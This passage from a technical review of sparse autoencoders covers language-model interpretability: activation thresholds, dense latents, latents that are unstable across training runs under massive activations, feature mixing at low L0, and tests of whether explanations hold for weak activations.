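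They suggested training with a higher L0 than seems best for interpretability, then reducing it. This fits the experiments on correlated features, where autoencoders that started dense and became sparser learned the right directions. It complicates the argument over weak activations, which may be valuable while the autoencoder is learning and matter much less afterwards.

In the same experiment, the researchers compared the strengths that the encoder and gradient pursuit assigned to one interpretable latent on each token. Both methods used the same vectors and decoder directions, with about 40 active latents per token. The two strengths were highly correlated where the feature was strongly present, but barely correlated at low strengths.

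If a weak activation measured a faint amount of the feature, two reasonable ways of measuring it should roughly agree. Their disagreement is therefore evidence against the view that weak activations carry information, though the researchers were unsure whether weak activations are mostly noise or whether the two methods detect faint features differently. A third possibility is that the strong latents leave a small remainder of the vector, which many different combinations of weak latents can reconstruct about equally well. The remainder would then be informative, and deleting it would hurt the model, but the choice of latents to reconstruct it would be largely arbitrary, so we could infer little about any one latent's feature from its weak activation. That would reconcile this result with the one from Pythia, although a comparison on one arbitrarily chosen latent is weak evidence.

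Google DeepMind's researchers also remarked that autoencoders often have many small activations that inflate L0 but matter little to the reconstruction or the loss. The apparent conflict with the Pythia test may arise because the two concern different numbers of activations. If strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the directions are at right angles, removing the weakest half adds 125 times as much squared error as removing the weakest tenth. Removing a small share of activations can therefore leave the reconstruction almost unchanged, even when removing a much larger share would damage it substantially.

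### Thresholds in published collections

Some researchers cut activations after training for practical reasons. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, trained 256 autoencoders on Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta. They trained with TopK ($k = 50$), then rescaled every decoder direction to length one and adjusted the encoder to match. Finally, they replaced TopK with a single fixed threshold, chosen so that an average of 50 latents fire per token. This gives much the same result as the fixed threshold that BatchTopK uses after training.

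Choosing $k$ in advance made training simpler, but it forced latents to compete for the $k$ active positions on each token. A fixed threshold removes that competition, so it restores some missed instances on tokens where many latents respond and removes weak firings on tokens where few do. The number of active latents per token (L0) can then drift on unfamiliar text. It rose from 50 to 55 on documents of about 8,000 tokens, eight times longer than the training passages.

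To test whether TopK latents are easier to interpret than ReLU ones, He and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, describe and grade 768 latents, half from each type of autoencoder. The grades did not differ significantly. But GPT-4o saw only the 20 passages that activated each latent most strongly, and the researchers acknowledge that the test might miss a benefit from removing weak activations.

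Researchers can also leave the autoencoder unchanged and apply a threshold only when choosing which activations to interpret. In *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced RouteSAE, a TopK autoencoder that takes its input from whichever layer a small routing network selects. To explain its latents, they collected only passages where the activation exceeded 15, and dropped any latent with fewer than four such passages. Raising this threshold improved the interpretation scores and left fewer latents to interpret.

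One would expect this improvement from looking only at strong activations, because the model that graded each latent saw the same selected passages. The weak activations remain and still contribute to the reconstruction. A description written this way is accurate only for activations above 15, so anyone who uses the latent to search for its feature needs to apply the same cutoff.

A cutoff of 15 also affects some designs more than others. Shi and colleagues retained more than 1,000 latents for the ReLU and gated autoencoders, over 3,000 for TopK and over 4,000 for RouteSAE. They retained about 200 for the crosscoder and suspected that its activations call for a lower cutoff. Shrinkage would put ReLU latents at a similar disadvantage, so the counts partly reflect the scale of the activations.

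### Whether the bargain is a good one

Someone can accept that weak activations carry information and still want to delete them. In the Pythia test, deleting the weaker half of the active latents raised loss by about 0.08, so the probability the model gives to the correct next token falls by roughly 8% on a typical token. A person reading the autoencoder's output then has half as many latents to consider on every token, and those that remain are the most likely to make sense. That seems a good tradeoff for tracing how a model produces a particular answer.

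But the 0.08 is an average, so the loss could rise by 0.08 on every token, or by 0.8 on one token in ten and not at all on the others. If the increase is concentrated in unusual passages, where the model depends on a faint cue, the average doesn't show it.

For someone who uses a latent as a detector, the average loss is beside the point. Suppose that a firing at a certain strength is correct with probability $p$, that a missed instance costs $C_{\text{miss}}$ and that a false alarm costs $C_{\text{false}}$. Acting on firings of that strength is worthwhile if

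$$p\, C_{\text{miss}} > (1 - p)\, C_{\text{false}}$$

The faintest activations of the Arabic latent were correct 25% of the time, so they are worth acting on if missing an Arabic passage is more than three times as bad as a false alarm. For a latent that detects requests for help with a weapon, a miss could easily be a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, in which case even activations that are correct 2% of the time are worth checking. Faint instances may also matter out of proportion to their number, because people trying to evade a detector have a reason to be indirect.

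This argument holds only if weak activations carry some real signal. In the previous section's invented example, only about one in 10,000 of the faintest firings above zero was correct, which is too few to be worth acting on in almost any detector. If a person has to review every alarm, many weak firings also take up time needed for the stronger ones.

Detection is also easier when the question concerns a whole passage. If a latent fires faintly on nine words of a request and strongly on the tenth, a high threshold still flags the request. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) argues that a language model's reliable evidence for a concept is concentrated in the extreme tail, on the few tokens where the concept is most active. That would make weak activations largely dispensable. However, the paper suggests that the evidence may be less concentrated in autoencoder latents, because a sparsity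 penalty shrinks the strongest activations and leaves the evidence spread over more tokens. If so, a high threshold would discard more evidence from a latent than from an ordinary concept direction.

### Feature sensitivity

Most checks on a latent begin with the passages where it fires, so they can find false positives but not missed instances. In its *Circuits Updates* of July 2024, Anthropic tried to measure a latent's sensitivity, or recall, which requires finding passages that contain the feature without using the latent to find them. The researchers had Claude rate 160,000 snippets of text from 0 to 10 for relevance to each of four concepts, then checked whether the corresponding latents from the Claude 3 Sonnet study fired anywhere in the relevant snippets. The Golden Gate Bridge was too rare for the test. For the brain science, tourist attraction and transit latents, the loose concept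 in the label did not fully match where the latent fired. The researchers found some evidence that several latents together represent a broad topic, but they were unsure whether that explained all the gaps.

This method depends on the label. If a latent labeled "transit infrastructure" doesn't activate on a passage about ferries, the latent may be unreliable, or the label may be too broad. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoided this problem by not using labels. They gave a language model 15 passages that activate a latent, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many activated the latent. For a latent that activates on "watermelon", the new passages might mention a watermelon-eating competition.

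They applied this to an autoencoder with about a million latents, from Google DeepMind's JumpReLU collection for Gemma 2 2B. Most latents did well. But of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on the usual interpretability check, 82 (about 6%) fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 (about 2%) fired on a fifth or fewer.

To check whether the new passages were just bad imitations, people judged a sample without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the 62 generated passages that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves. The latents had evidently missed texts that human readers saw as clear instances.

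If a latent can fail to activate on text that plainly shows its feature, then activation strength is an unreliable guide to how clearly the feature is present. In that case, some activations just above a threshold are likely to come from clear instances too, and raising the threshold would remove them.

Results across autoencoders partly support this view. Tian and colleagues found that, with the number of latents held fixed, average sensitivity rose with L0, even after they controlled for how often each latent fires. Recall also rose with L0 on the artificial data in *SynthSAEBench*. Letting more weak activations through seems to reduce missed instances, as we would expect if weak activations carry information.

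ReLU autoencoders have no threshold above zero, yet their latents had the lowest sensitivity of the seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and were among the lowest on a smaller Pythia model. This may be because the autoencoders being compared had similar L0. If many of a ReLU autoencoder's firings are noise, it has to miss more real instances to reach the same total. The researchers caution that the differences between designs are noisy, but the results show no sign that replacing a ReLU with a threshold makes a latent miss more real instances when L0 stays the same.

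The number of latents had a clearer effect. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for autoencoders with 65,000 latents and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million, so the larger ones missed about twice as many instances. Tian and colleagues mention one known cause, in which a general latent for mathematics does not fire on algebra because a more specific latent fires instead. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found a related pattern in image models. In all four designs tested on bird photographs with labelled attributes, a group of latents matched an attribute better than any single latent did. Other latents may therefore still capture an instance that one latent misses.

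These scores probably overstate the latents' sensitivity. The test excluded any latent that had fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens or needed more than a short stretch of context. For the million-latent autoencoders, these two filters removed 79% of the sample. Ten of the 15 examples for each latent were its strongest, so the new passages mostly resembled strong instances, and sensitivity to weak ones could well be lower.

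The study recorded only whether a latent fired. The pre-activations on the missed passages would show how many of the misses the threshold caused. If a missed passage's pre-activation is just below the threshold, a lower threshold would recover that instance, and someone could count the false positives it adds. If the pre-activation is zero or negative, the encoder didn't detect the feature, and no threshold would recover the instance.

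## The case that thresholds move the problem elsewhere

The noise view and the information view disagree about the activations that a threshold removes, while a third view concerns the activations that remain. In a ReLU autoencoder, the L1 penalty discourages large activations. TopK, BatchTopK and the original version of JumpReLU drop that penalty and limit only how many latents fire. Training can meet this limit in many ways, some of which produce other kinds of uninterpretable firing, often at strengths well above the weak end of the range.

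The evidence concerns latents that fire on a large share of tokens, latents that change from one training run to the next, and latents that mix several features. The threshold may cause each of these faults or may only fail to prevent it. In the second case, adding a penalty might fix the fault, and the threshold could stay.

### Latents that fire on a large share of tokens

When DeepMind's researchers tested JumpReLU on Gemma 2 9B, they also counted dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens. TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders consistently had more of them than gated ones. Dense latents were still rare, making up less than 0.06% of the 131,072 latents (at most 78) even in the autoencoders with the highest L0.

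However, dense latents make up a much larger share of the active latents on a token than that percentage suggests. If there were 79 of them, each firing on at least a tenth of tokens, an average token would have at least about 8 active dense latents. All these autoencoders had an L0 under 100, so at least one active latent in 12 or 13 would be dense. If the dense latents fired on 30% of tokens on average, about 24 would be active on an average token.

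A limit on the number of active latents favors dense ones. In an orthonormal dictionary, an activation of 10 reduces the squared error by 100 and an activation of 1 reduces it by only 1, yet each counts as one active latent. A latent therefore reduces the total error most when many tokens have large values along its direction. An L1 penalty would be ten times as large for the activation of 10 as for the activation of 1. In an online discussion of JumpReLU, one of its developers guessed that restoring the L1 penalty would remove the dense latents. The team had found that this worsened reconstruction at a given sparsity, but had not checked its effect on the dense latents.

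Gated autoencoders look worse when the cutoff is lowered to 1% of tokens. They had about as many latents firing more often than that as JumpReLU autoencoders did, and considerably more among the autoencoders with the best reconstruction. Perhaps they spread the same signals over several latents that each fire less often.

Frequent firing also occurs without any threshold. In an informal experiment on an autoencoder with 8,192 latents and an L1 penalty, a researcher deleted the quarter of latents (2,041) that fired on more than 3.8% of tokens. The remaining latents reconstructed the activations less well than another autoencoder with the same L0, but preserved slightly more of the language model's performance. The researcher concluded that frequent latents may mostly reconstruct things that matter little to the model's predictions.

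### DeepMind's attempt to remove them

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to remove dense latents from JumpReLU autoencoders by changing the sparsity penalty. Let $q_i$ be the share of tokens on which latent $i$ fires. The average L0 penalty is $\lambda \sum_i q_i$, which depends only on the total firing rate. One latent that fires on half of all tokens adds as much to this penalty as 500 latents that each fire on one token in a thousand. TopK doesn't distinguish these cases either, because $k$ also fixes only the total.

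The researchers added a term that grows with the square of the frequency. With $q_0$ as the frequency at which this term becomes as large as the ordinary one, the penalty is

$$\lambda \sum_i q_i\left(1 + \frac{q_i}{q_0}\right)$$

In this method the penalty trains only the thresholds, so it raises the thresholds of latents that fire too often. Slightly raising a latent's threshold now reduces the penalty by $\lambda(1 + 2q_i/q_0)$ for each firing it removes, instead of $\lambda$. With $q_0 = 0.1$, the reduction is $1.02\,\lambda$ for a latent that fires on one token in a thousand and $11\,\lambda$ for one that fires on half of them. In the orthonormal dictionary, the best threshold for the second latent would be $\sqrt{11}$, or 3.3, times the usual one while it still fired that often. The new penalty therefore removes the weaker activations of dense latents and barely affects rare latents.

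Smith and colleagues trained autoencoders with 131,000 latents on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. The new penalty removed most of the dense latents without visibly changing how often the others fired. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with the standard penalty at the same L0, but it still compared well with TopK and gated autoencoders. DeepMind had earlier suspected that removing dense latents might bring JumpReLU's reconstruction back towards the level of gated autoencoders, but this mostly did not happen.

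A few dozen dense latents barely affect an average explanation score over the whole dictionary, so the team also weighted each latent's score by how often it fires. If almost every latent in an autoencoder detected one particular pair of words, while a small remainder reconstructed the entire input, the unweighted average would be excellent even though the latents reconstructing the input were meaningless. The new penalty had a neutral to positive effect on the weighted score.

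The researchers were unsure whether they had improved anything. Training might simply divide a dense latent into several less frequent ones that are just as hard to interpret, which they described as "sweeping the problem under the rug". Splitting does lower the penalty. With $q_0 = 0.1$, a latent that fires on half of all tokens incurs a penalty of $3\,\lambda$, while ten latents that share its firings equally incur $0.75\,\lambda$ in total. One reader objected that such a split could raise explanation scores while moving the dictionary further from what the language model represents. In its replies, the team agreed that this was plausible and said it would have checked further if it had been continuing its work on sparse autoencoders. DeepMind's later Gemma Scope 2 collection still includes a penalty on latents that fire too often.

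### Whether dense latents track real signals

Removing dense latents makes sense only if they are mistakes. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) argues that many are not. Rajamanoharan, who had helped design the new penalty, co-wrote the paper.

Their main experiment tested whether dense latents come from the training method or from the activations. They took an autoencoder trained on a late layer of Gemma 2 2B and found the subspace that its dense latents span, which is the set of all directions that combinations of those latents can produce. They then deleted that part of every activation vector and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned far fewer dense latents. As a control, they instead deleted the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, and the new autoencoder learned dense latents again. Longer training did not reduce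 the number of dense latents.

So something in the activations makes dense latents appear. That doesn't prove each dense latent tracks a feature, because the autoencoder may divide a real signal arbitrarily among its latents.

The geometry suggests what some of the signals are. Most of the densest latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Sun and colleagues measured this with a score for each latent:

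$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(\mathbf{w}_i, \mathbf{w}_j)\,\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j)$$

If another latent's encoder and decoder directions are both opposite to those of latent $i$, both cosines are close to −1 and their product is close to 1. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9.

Pairs like these make sense if the language model stores a quantity that can be positive or negative. A latent's activation can't be negative, so the autoencoder needs one latent for positive values and another for negative ones. If the quantity is positive on half of all tokens and negative on the rest, each latent fires about half the time. A weak activation then means that the quantity is close to zero, which is as informative as any other value. A threshold of 0.5 would make every value between −0.5 and 0.5 look the same.

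Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents they could explain into six groups:

- Position latents follow the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text.
- Context-binding latents fire over long blocks of text that share a topic, but the topic differs from one text to another.
- Nullspace latents lie along directions that have little direct effect on which token the model predicts. Some affect how confident the prediction is.
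- Alphabet latents raise or lower the probability of next tokens that start with a certain letter.
- Meaningful-word latents distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from other words.
- PCA latents follow the direction along which the activation vectors vary most.

For the position latents, the researchers measured each activation vector's projection onto the latent's decoder direction instead of using the latent's own activation. They suspected that this direction carries positional information even when the latent's value is below the threshold. If so, the threshold discards part of a useful signal.

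The alphabet latents show that a latent can seem uninterpretable when it isn't. One of them fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 next tokens it affects most begin with R. Someone who looks only at the text where it fires may find no pattern, because the latent relates to what the model is about to write. In the layer the researchers examined most closely, 21 alphabet latents were dense, a fifth of all the dense latents in that layer.

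Context-binding latents are a harder case because what they represent seems to depend on the text. In one article, a pair of latents seemed to follow facts about a casino and the search for its buyer. In another text, the same pair seemed to follow healthcare and a press conference. When the researchers increased one latent's activation, the model's continuation often moved towards the topic that latent had followed in that text. A language model then judged which of the two latents each continuation fitted. For the pairs that responded best, it found at most about 5% of continuations unclear when shown examples from the same text, but between 53% and 80% unclear when shown examples from other texts. If these latents work as the researchers suspect, no fixed description fits them at any activation strength, so a threshold would not help.

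The team explained fewer than half of the dense latents and thinks some of the rest may be noisy mixtures of sparse features. A penalty on frequent firing depends only on frequency, so it can't separate these mixtures from the position latents.

Thresholds don't cause dense latents, because the signals these latents represent are already in the language model's activations, and latents also fire often under a light L1 penalty. But thresholded designs don't penalize large activations more than small ones, so they do less than gated autoencoders to discourage latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens.

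A workshop abstract with almost the same title, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that the dense latents span much the same subspace when training starts from a different random seed, although the individual latents change.

### Latents that change between training runs

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same kind of instability in the latents that seem to matter most. It arises because, in many language models, a few numbers in the activation vectors become enormous on a few tokens, often the first token of a text. These massive activations can account for nearly all the variance. In the middle layers of the ten models Delisle and Tan studied, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1).

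They trained several autoencoders on each model with different random seeds. The standard set-up used TopK autoencoders with $k = 64$, trained on 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text. For each latent, they set its activation to zero and measured how much the language model's prediction loss rose. They then selected the 50 latents with the largest increases. They counted a latent as shared if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of some latent in another run.

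In five of the models, the most important latents were less reproducible than latents picked at random, the opposite of what one would expect. Of the top 50, 43 to 48 had no match in another run, whereas a random 50 would have included only 19 to 27 without a match.

A simple case shows why. Suppose an activation vector is $a\,\mathbf{v}$, where $\mathbf{v}$ is the dominant direction and has length one. A single latent that points along $\mathbf{v}$ reconstructs it perfectly with an activation of $a$. So do two latents that lean away from $\mathbf{v}$ on opposite sides:

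$$\mathbf{d}_1 = \cos\theta\,\mathbf{v} + \sin\theta\,\mathbf{u}, \qquad \mathbf{d}_2 = \cos\theta\,\mathbf{v} - \sin\theta\,\mathbf{u}$$

Here $\mathbf{u}$ is any direction perpendicular to $\mathbf{v}$. If both latents fire at $a/(2\cos\theta)$, their components along $\mathbf{u}$ cancel and the sum is exactly $a\,\mathbf{v}$. Because TopK allows 64 active latents, it does not favor the single latent over the pair, and every choice of $\mathbf{u}$ and $\theta$ works equally well, so each training run can learn a different set of latents.

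The pair also looks far more important than it is. At $\theta = 80°$, each latent has to fire at $2.9\,a$. Deleting one leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled, which raises the squared error from zero to $8.3\,a^2$. Deleting the single aligned latent would raise it to only $a^2$. In four of the models, Delisle and Tan removed just the sideways part of each top-50 latent's contribution, and this reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage caused by deleting the latents entirely.

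They call these latents tiles. Each model had between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1% of the latents in use, and at most 2.6% of the tiles recurred in another run. Under 3% of tokens in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B have massive activations. On those tokens, about 63 of the 64 active latents pointed at least slightly along the dominant direction. But in Qwen, 27 of the 64 active latents also did so on ordinary tokens.

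The researchers then compared five designs. The table gives the percentage of the top 50 latents that recur in another run.

| Model | Variance along PC1 | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6 | 33 | 32 | 47 | 97 |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 11 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 56 | 62 | 61 | 99 | 97 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 10 | 14 | 12 | 86 | 98.5 |
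| Pythia-6.9B | 95.7% | 10 | 18 | 26 | 15 | 97 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.4% | 9 | 9.5 | 14.5 | 87 | 96.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 80.5 | 72.5 | 76 | 79 | 97 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 90 | 90 | 75 | 63 | 95 |

The ReLU autoencoders share at least 95% in every case. In the first six models, the three designs without a size penalty share a smaller fraction of their top latents than of all their latents. Neither Gemma model has this problem under any design. This fits the explanation, since PC1 dominates those two models least.

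Sharing varies widely among gated autoencoders, partly because of their settings. Raising the gate penalty from 7 to 8 on Pythia-6.9B increased sharing from 15% to 77%. The gated design applies its L1 penalty only to the gate values, so the researchers added one on the activations themselves, which increased sharing in GPT-2 from 11% to as much as 98%.

The JumpReLU column needs more caution because Delisle and Tan set the thresholds from the data and readjusted them periodically, whereas the original method learns them with an L0 penalty. They also trained some autoencoders with learned thresholds, but reported only sparsity, reconstruction error and prediction loss for those. It's unclear from theory what effect learned thresholds would have. An L0 penalty is twice as large for two tiles as for one aligned latent, so it might eliminate some tiles. But in DeepMind's version the penalty trains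 only the thresholds, so it can't turn a tile towards the dominant direction.

An L1 penalty favours the single latent much more directly. In the example with $\theta = 80°$, the pair's activations add up to $5.8\,a$, so its penalty is nearly six times the single latent's. Delisle and Tan tested this by adding a small L1 term to TopK on GPT-2, with five seeds for each setting. Top-50 sharing rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 fell from 64.00 to 63.47 and the reconstruction error outside PC1 fell from 0.1394 to 0.1387, both by less than 1%.

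The TopK cutoff was there both times, so this is strong evidence that the missing size penalty causes the instability and the threshold only fails to prevent it. However, the repair is less complete than it appears from the headline number. The number of latents partly aligned with PC1 grew from 65 to about 1,300, and they still made up 73% of the top 50. These latents had become reproducible, but not necessarily interpretable. The right penalty strength also depends on the set-up. In another GPT-2 experiment with somewhat different training settings, the same penalty weight of 0.3 left only 53 latents in use and an L0 of 0.05.

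Another repair, called bypass, keeps the sparsity rule but subtracts the PC1 component from every activation vector, trains the autoencoder on the remainder, and adds the component back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, top-50 sharing rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an existing autoencoder, excluding the PC1-aligned latents from the ranking works almost as well.

Bypass also indicates how hard the tiles were to interpret. One language model described the 100 most important latents in Pythia-1.4B, and another ran a detection test on the descriptions. The score was 0.55 before bypass and 0.73 after it, where 0.5 is chance. When the two language models swapped roles, the scores were 0.67 and 0.74. But on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, scores fell after bypass.

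The instability matters more for some uses than for others. Leaving the first token of each passage out of the ranking on GPT-2 raised top-50 sharing from 5.5% to 70% without retraining, so someone studying ordinary words in GPT-2 can avoid most of the problem. Someone who uses FVU to choose an autoencoder is more exposed, because near-perfect reconstruction of PC1 can hide large errors elsewhere. Bypass barely changes the dictionary as a whole. With or without it, only 44% to 68% of all latents recur in another run, so most of the instability between runs has some other cause.

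### Latents that mix features when too few can fire

With dense latents and tiles, the autoencoder has active latents it can use on a dominant signal. The opposite problem arises when it has too few. The main evidence comes from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments on artificial data, in which an L0 slightly below the true number of features spoiled a correct autoencoder.

The mixing follows from ordinary regression. Suppose that features A and B each have strength 1 when present, and that A's latent always fires correctly but B's never makes the cutoff. The reconstruction can then represent B only through the decoder's constant vector and A's decoder direction. The smallest average squared error comes from giving A's direction a B component equal to

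$$P(B \mid A) - P(B \mid \text{not } A)$$

If B is present on 70% of tokens with A and 40% of tokens without it, the component is 0.3. If B is present on 10% of tokens with A and still 40% of tokens without it, the component is −0.3. These are the positive and negative components that appeared in the experiments. Features stay separate only if they are uncorrelated.

In the artificial data with 50 features, of which 11 are present on average, an L0 of 5 damaged every latent, especially those for the most common features. An L0 of 18 also produced latents that mixed features, but many others remained correct. Too many weak activations therefore harmed the dictionary less than too few.

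Reconstruction error favours such mixtures. With an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained autoencoders explained more than twice as much variance as one built from the true features, although their latents barely resembled any of those features. Researchers usually compare designs by plotting reconstruction against L0, which would lead them to reject a perfect autoencoder at any L0 below the true one.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore propose a different way to find the right L0, which relies on a typical token containing very few of the features in a dictionary. If every latent tracks one feature, most decoder directions should have almost no overlap with a given activation vector. If the latents are mixtures, many decoder directions will overlap with the vector because it contains a feature they have absorbed. For example, suppose B is present in a token at strength 5 and A is absent. A correct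 direction for A has a dot product of 0 with the vector, but one that has absorbed 0.3 of B has a dot product of 1.5.

The method has four steps:

1. Train autoencoders at several values of L0.
2. For each one, take a batch of $b$ tokens, subtract the decoder's constant vector, and compute the dot product of every token's vector with every decoder direction.
3. Sort all these products from largest to smallest and take the one in position $n \times b$. This is the $n$th decoder projection score.
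4. Choose the L0 with the lowest score.

The number $n$ should be well above any plausible L0, so that the score comes from latents that ought to be inactive, but no more than about half the number of latents. On the artificial data, the score was lowest at the correct L0 of 11 for both $n = 12$ and $n = 18$. The score hardly rose when L0 was just above 11, so it shows more clearly when L0 is too low than when it is slightly too high. The average cosine similarity between decoder directions also worked.

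The researchers tried the score on BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents. On Gemma 2 2B, the L0 with the best score also gave the best sparse probing results. That is encouraging, but real feature directions overlap, so the score can't fall to zero even for a correct dictionary, and nobody can check the chosen L0 against the true features. The method also requires training a series of autoencoders.

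A learned threshold may make the search easier. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained JumpReLU autoencoders with Anthropic's recipe on the artificial data, a wide range of penalty weights gave an L0 close to the correct 11. This is probably because the thresholds had reached the gap between noise and real instances, where there are no activations for a somewhat larger penalty to remove.

Here a threshold that is too high does cause the fault, because it silences real instances and the other latents learn to make up for them. An L1 penalty heavy enough to silence the same instances should have much the same effect. Adding a size penalty, which helped with the tiles, would therefore not help here and might make the mixing worse by silencing still more latents. The remedy is to let more latents fire, which also lets some of the weak activations back in.

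## Whether explanations hold better from weak to strong activations

If thresholds mainly removed noise, a description of a thresholded latent should fit its weakest remaining activations almost as well as its strongest. Few studies score latents separately at different strengths. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did so in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. They trained a TopK autoencoder with 32 active latents per token on each of four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small open language model.

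### Finding the passage that doesn't belong

Their main test, intruder detection, adapts an older one in which people look for the word that doesn't belong in a list. It has four steps:

1. Pick a latent and, at random, one of its activation deciles.
2. Take four passages of 32 tokens on which the latent fires at a strength in that decile, and highlight the tokens where it fires.
3. Add an intruder, which is a passage where this latent is silent but other latents fire, and highlight a similar number of its tokens at random.
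4. Show all five to a person or a language model and ask which one doesn't belong.

Guessing in intruder detection gives 20% accuracy. The test uses no written description, so bad wording can't lower the score, but the score also doesn't show whether a particular description fits. Suppose a latent fires strongly on chemistry and weakly on cooking. The intruder would be easy to find among four weakly activating passages about cooking, even though the label "chemistry" would be wrong for all four. Intruder detection measures only whether activations of similar strength have something in common, so it can make weak activations look better than a test of one description across all activation strengths would.

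The researchers took the test themselves on 56 latents, without knowing which decile the passages came from. They found the intruder 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time in the highest deciles. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. The researchers tested each latent only 10 to 20 times, so the human results for any one decile are uncertain by around ten percentage points either way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given more passages per latent. Its scores put the latents in much the same order as the human scores did (a rank correlation of 0.85), but were usually lower.

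Explanations were less accurate for weaker activations. Accuracy was up to 20% higher in the top decile of activation strength than in the bottom one, which was still well above chance. So the decline that Anthropic saw in ReLU autoencoders also occurs under TopK. This isn't very surprising, because TopK sets no minimum strength. The study had no ReLU autoencoder for comparison, so TopK may still have made the decline less steep. It also didn't test JumpReLU, which does set a minimum.

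The decline also varied between latents. Paulo and Belrose grouped the latents by overall accuracy and found that the best group, at 80% or more, stayed above 75% even in its lowest deciles. Accuracy fell more steeply in the other groups. They take this as evidence that weak activations can carry information. Part of the result comes from the grouping, since a latent can't average over 80% without doing well in most deciles. But a latent with nine perfect deciles and one at chance would still average 92%, so the grouping doesn't fully explain the high accuracy in the lowest deciles. For the best group, at least, a threshold would have little noise to remove.

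Quirke and colleagues describe a latent that a threshold could help more. It comes from a TopK transcoder they trained on the same language model. A transcoder is similar to an autoencoder, but it predicts the output of part of a layer from that part's input. In its top seven deciles, the latent fires inside the documentation strings of Python code. In the lower deciles, it also fires in a wide range of text unrelated to code. The automated description mentions comments, code blocks and parameters, so it fits the upper deciles but fails in the lower ones.

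### Comparing weak passages with strong ones

Paulo and Belrose then changed the test so that the latent fires on all five passages. Four come from one activation decile and the intruder comes from another. This shows whether the latent's meaning changes with how strongly it fires.

If most latents only registered whether a feature was present, passages from every decile would look alike, and accuracy would be close to 20% throughout. If most latents measured a degree, such as how angry a passage is, neighbouring deciles would be hard to tell apart and distant ones would be easy. A weak intruder among four strong passages would also stand out about as clearly as a strong intruder among four weak ones.

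Llama 3.1 70B's results on this test showed neither pattern. The model picked out a lowest-decile passage among four highest-decile passages 51% of the time. With the deciles reversed, its accuracy was only about 13%, worse than guessing. Among four weakly activating passages, it essentially never beat chance, whichever decile the intruder came from.

The 51% rules out the idea that most latents have one meaning and are simply on or off. The asymmetry is more informative about the causes of weak activation. A strong passage doesn't stand out among four weak ones. It would if weak activations usually had a consistent second meaning, because the four weak passages would share that meaning, as in the cooking example. It would also stand out, as the clearest case, if weak activations were usually fainter instances of the same property.

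The asymmetry would be better explained if the weak passages were a mixture of real instances and a good deal of noise. Suppose half of them fit the latent's strong pattern, half are unrelated to anything, and the model picks at random among the passages that don't fit. It would find a weak intruder among four strong passages 60% of the time, but a strong intruder among four weak ones only about 1% of the time, because at least one of the weak passages would nearly always look more out of place. The measured rates of 51% and 13% are less extreme but differ in the same direction.

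These are averages over latents from one very small language model, and they may hide a few latents whose activation strength does measure a degree. Paulo and Belrose think such latents probably exist. They also tried a test that needs much less compute, which compares passages by their embeddings, numerical summaries of what a text is about. Most deciles were hard to distinguish with this test, and the top decile was the main exception. They suspect that the surrounding text is similar at every strength and that the difference lies in the exact token on which the latent fires, which embeddings mostly don't capture.

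### Ratings of different designs

Most comparisons between designs give each latent a single score for its whole activation range. In the JumpReLU study by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, human raters each judged one latent from each of 81 autoencoders, in random order. The autoencoders had L0 close to 20, 75 or 150. This gave 405 ratings, or 135 for each of the three designs. With 135 ratings, a share of around 60% has a margin of error of about plus or minus eight percentage points. The similar ratings for gated, TopK and JumpReLU latents therefore rule out a large difference but not a moderate one.

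The automated part of the study was much bigger, covering 1,000 latents from each of 154 autoencoders. Gemini Flash, a Google language model, wrote a description of each latent from passages on which the latent fired at various strengths, with the strengths converted to whole numbers from 0 to 10. It then took the simulation test using that description. JumpReLU scored slightly higher on average than gated, but the differences between designs were small compared with the spread among latents within each design. A JumpReLU autoencoder with random weights scored much lower, though still above zero.

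This test gives limited evidence about weak activations for two reasons. First, Gemini Flash made its predictions on the same passages it had used to write the description, so a description that merely listed the subjects of those passages could score well and fail on new text. Second, a simulation score is a correlation, so strong activations dominate it. For example, a latent might fire at 10 on ten of 100 tokens, at 1 on twenty others, and not at all on the rest. Predictions that matched the ten strong activations exactly and were zero elsewhere would score 0.99, despite missing two thirds of the firings.

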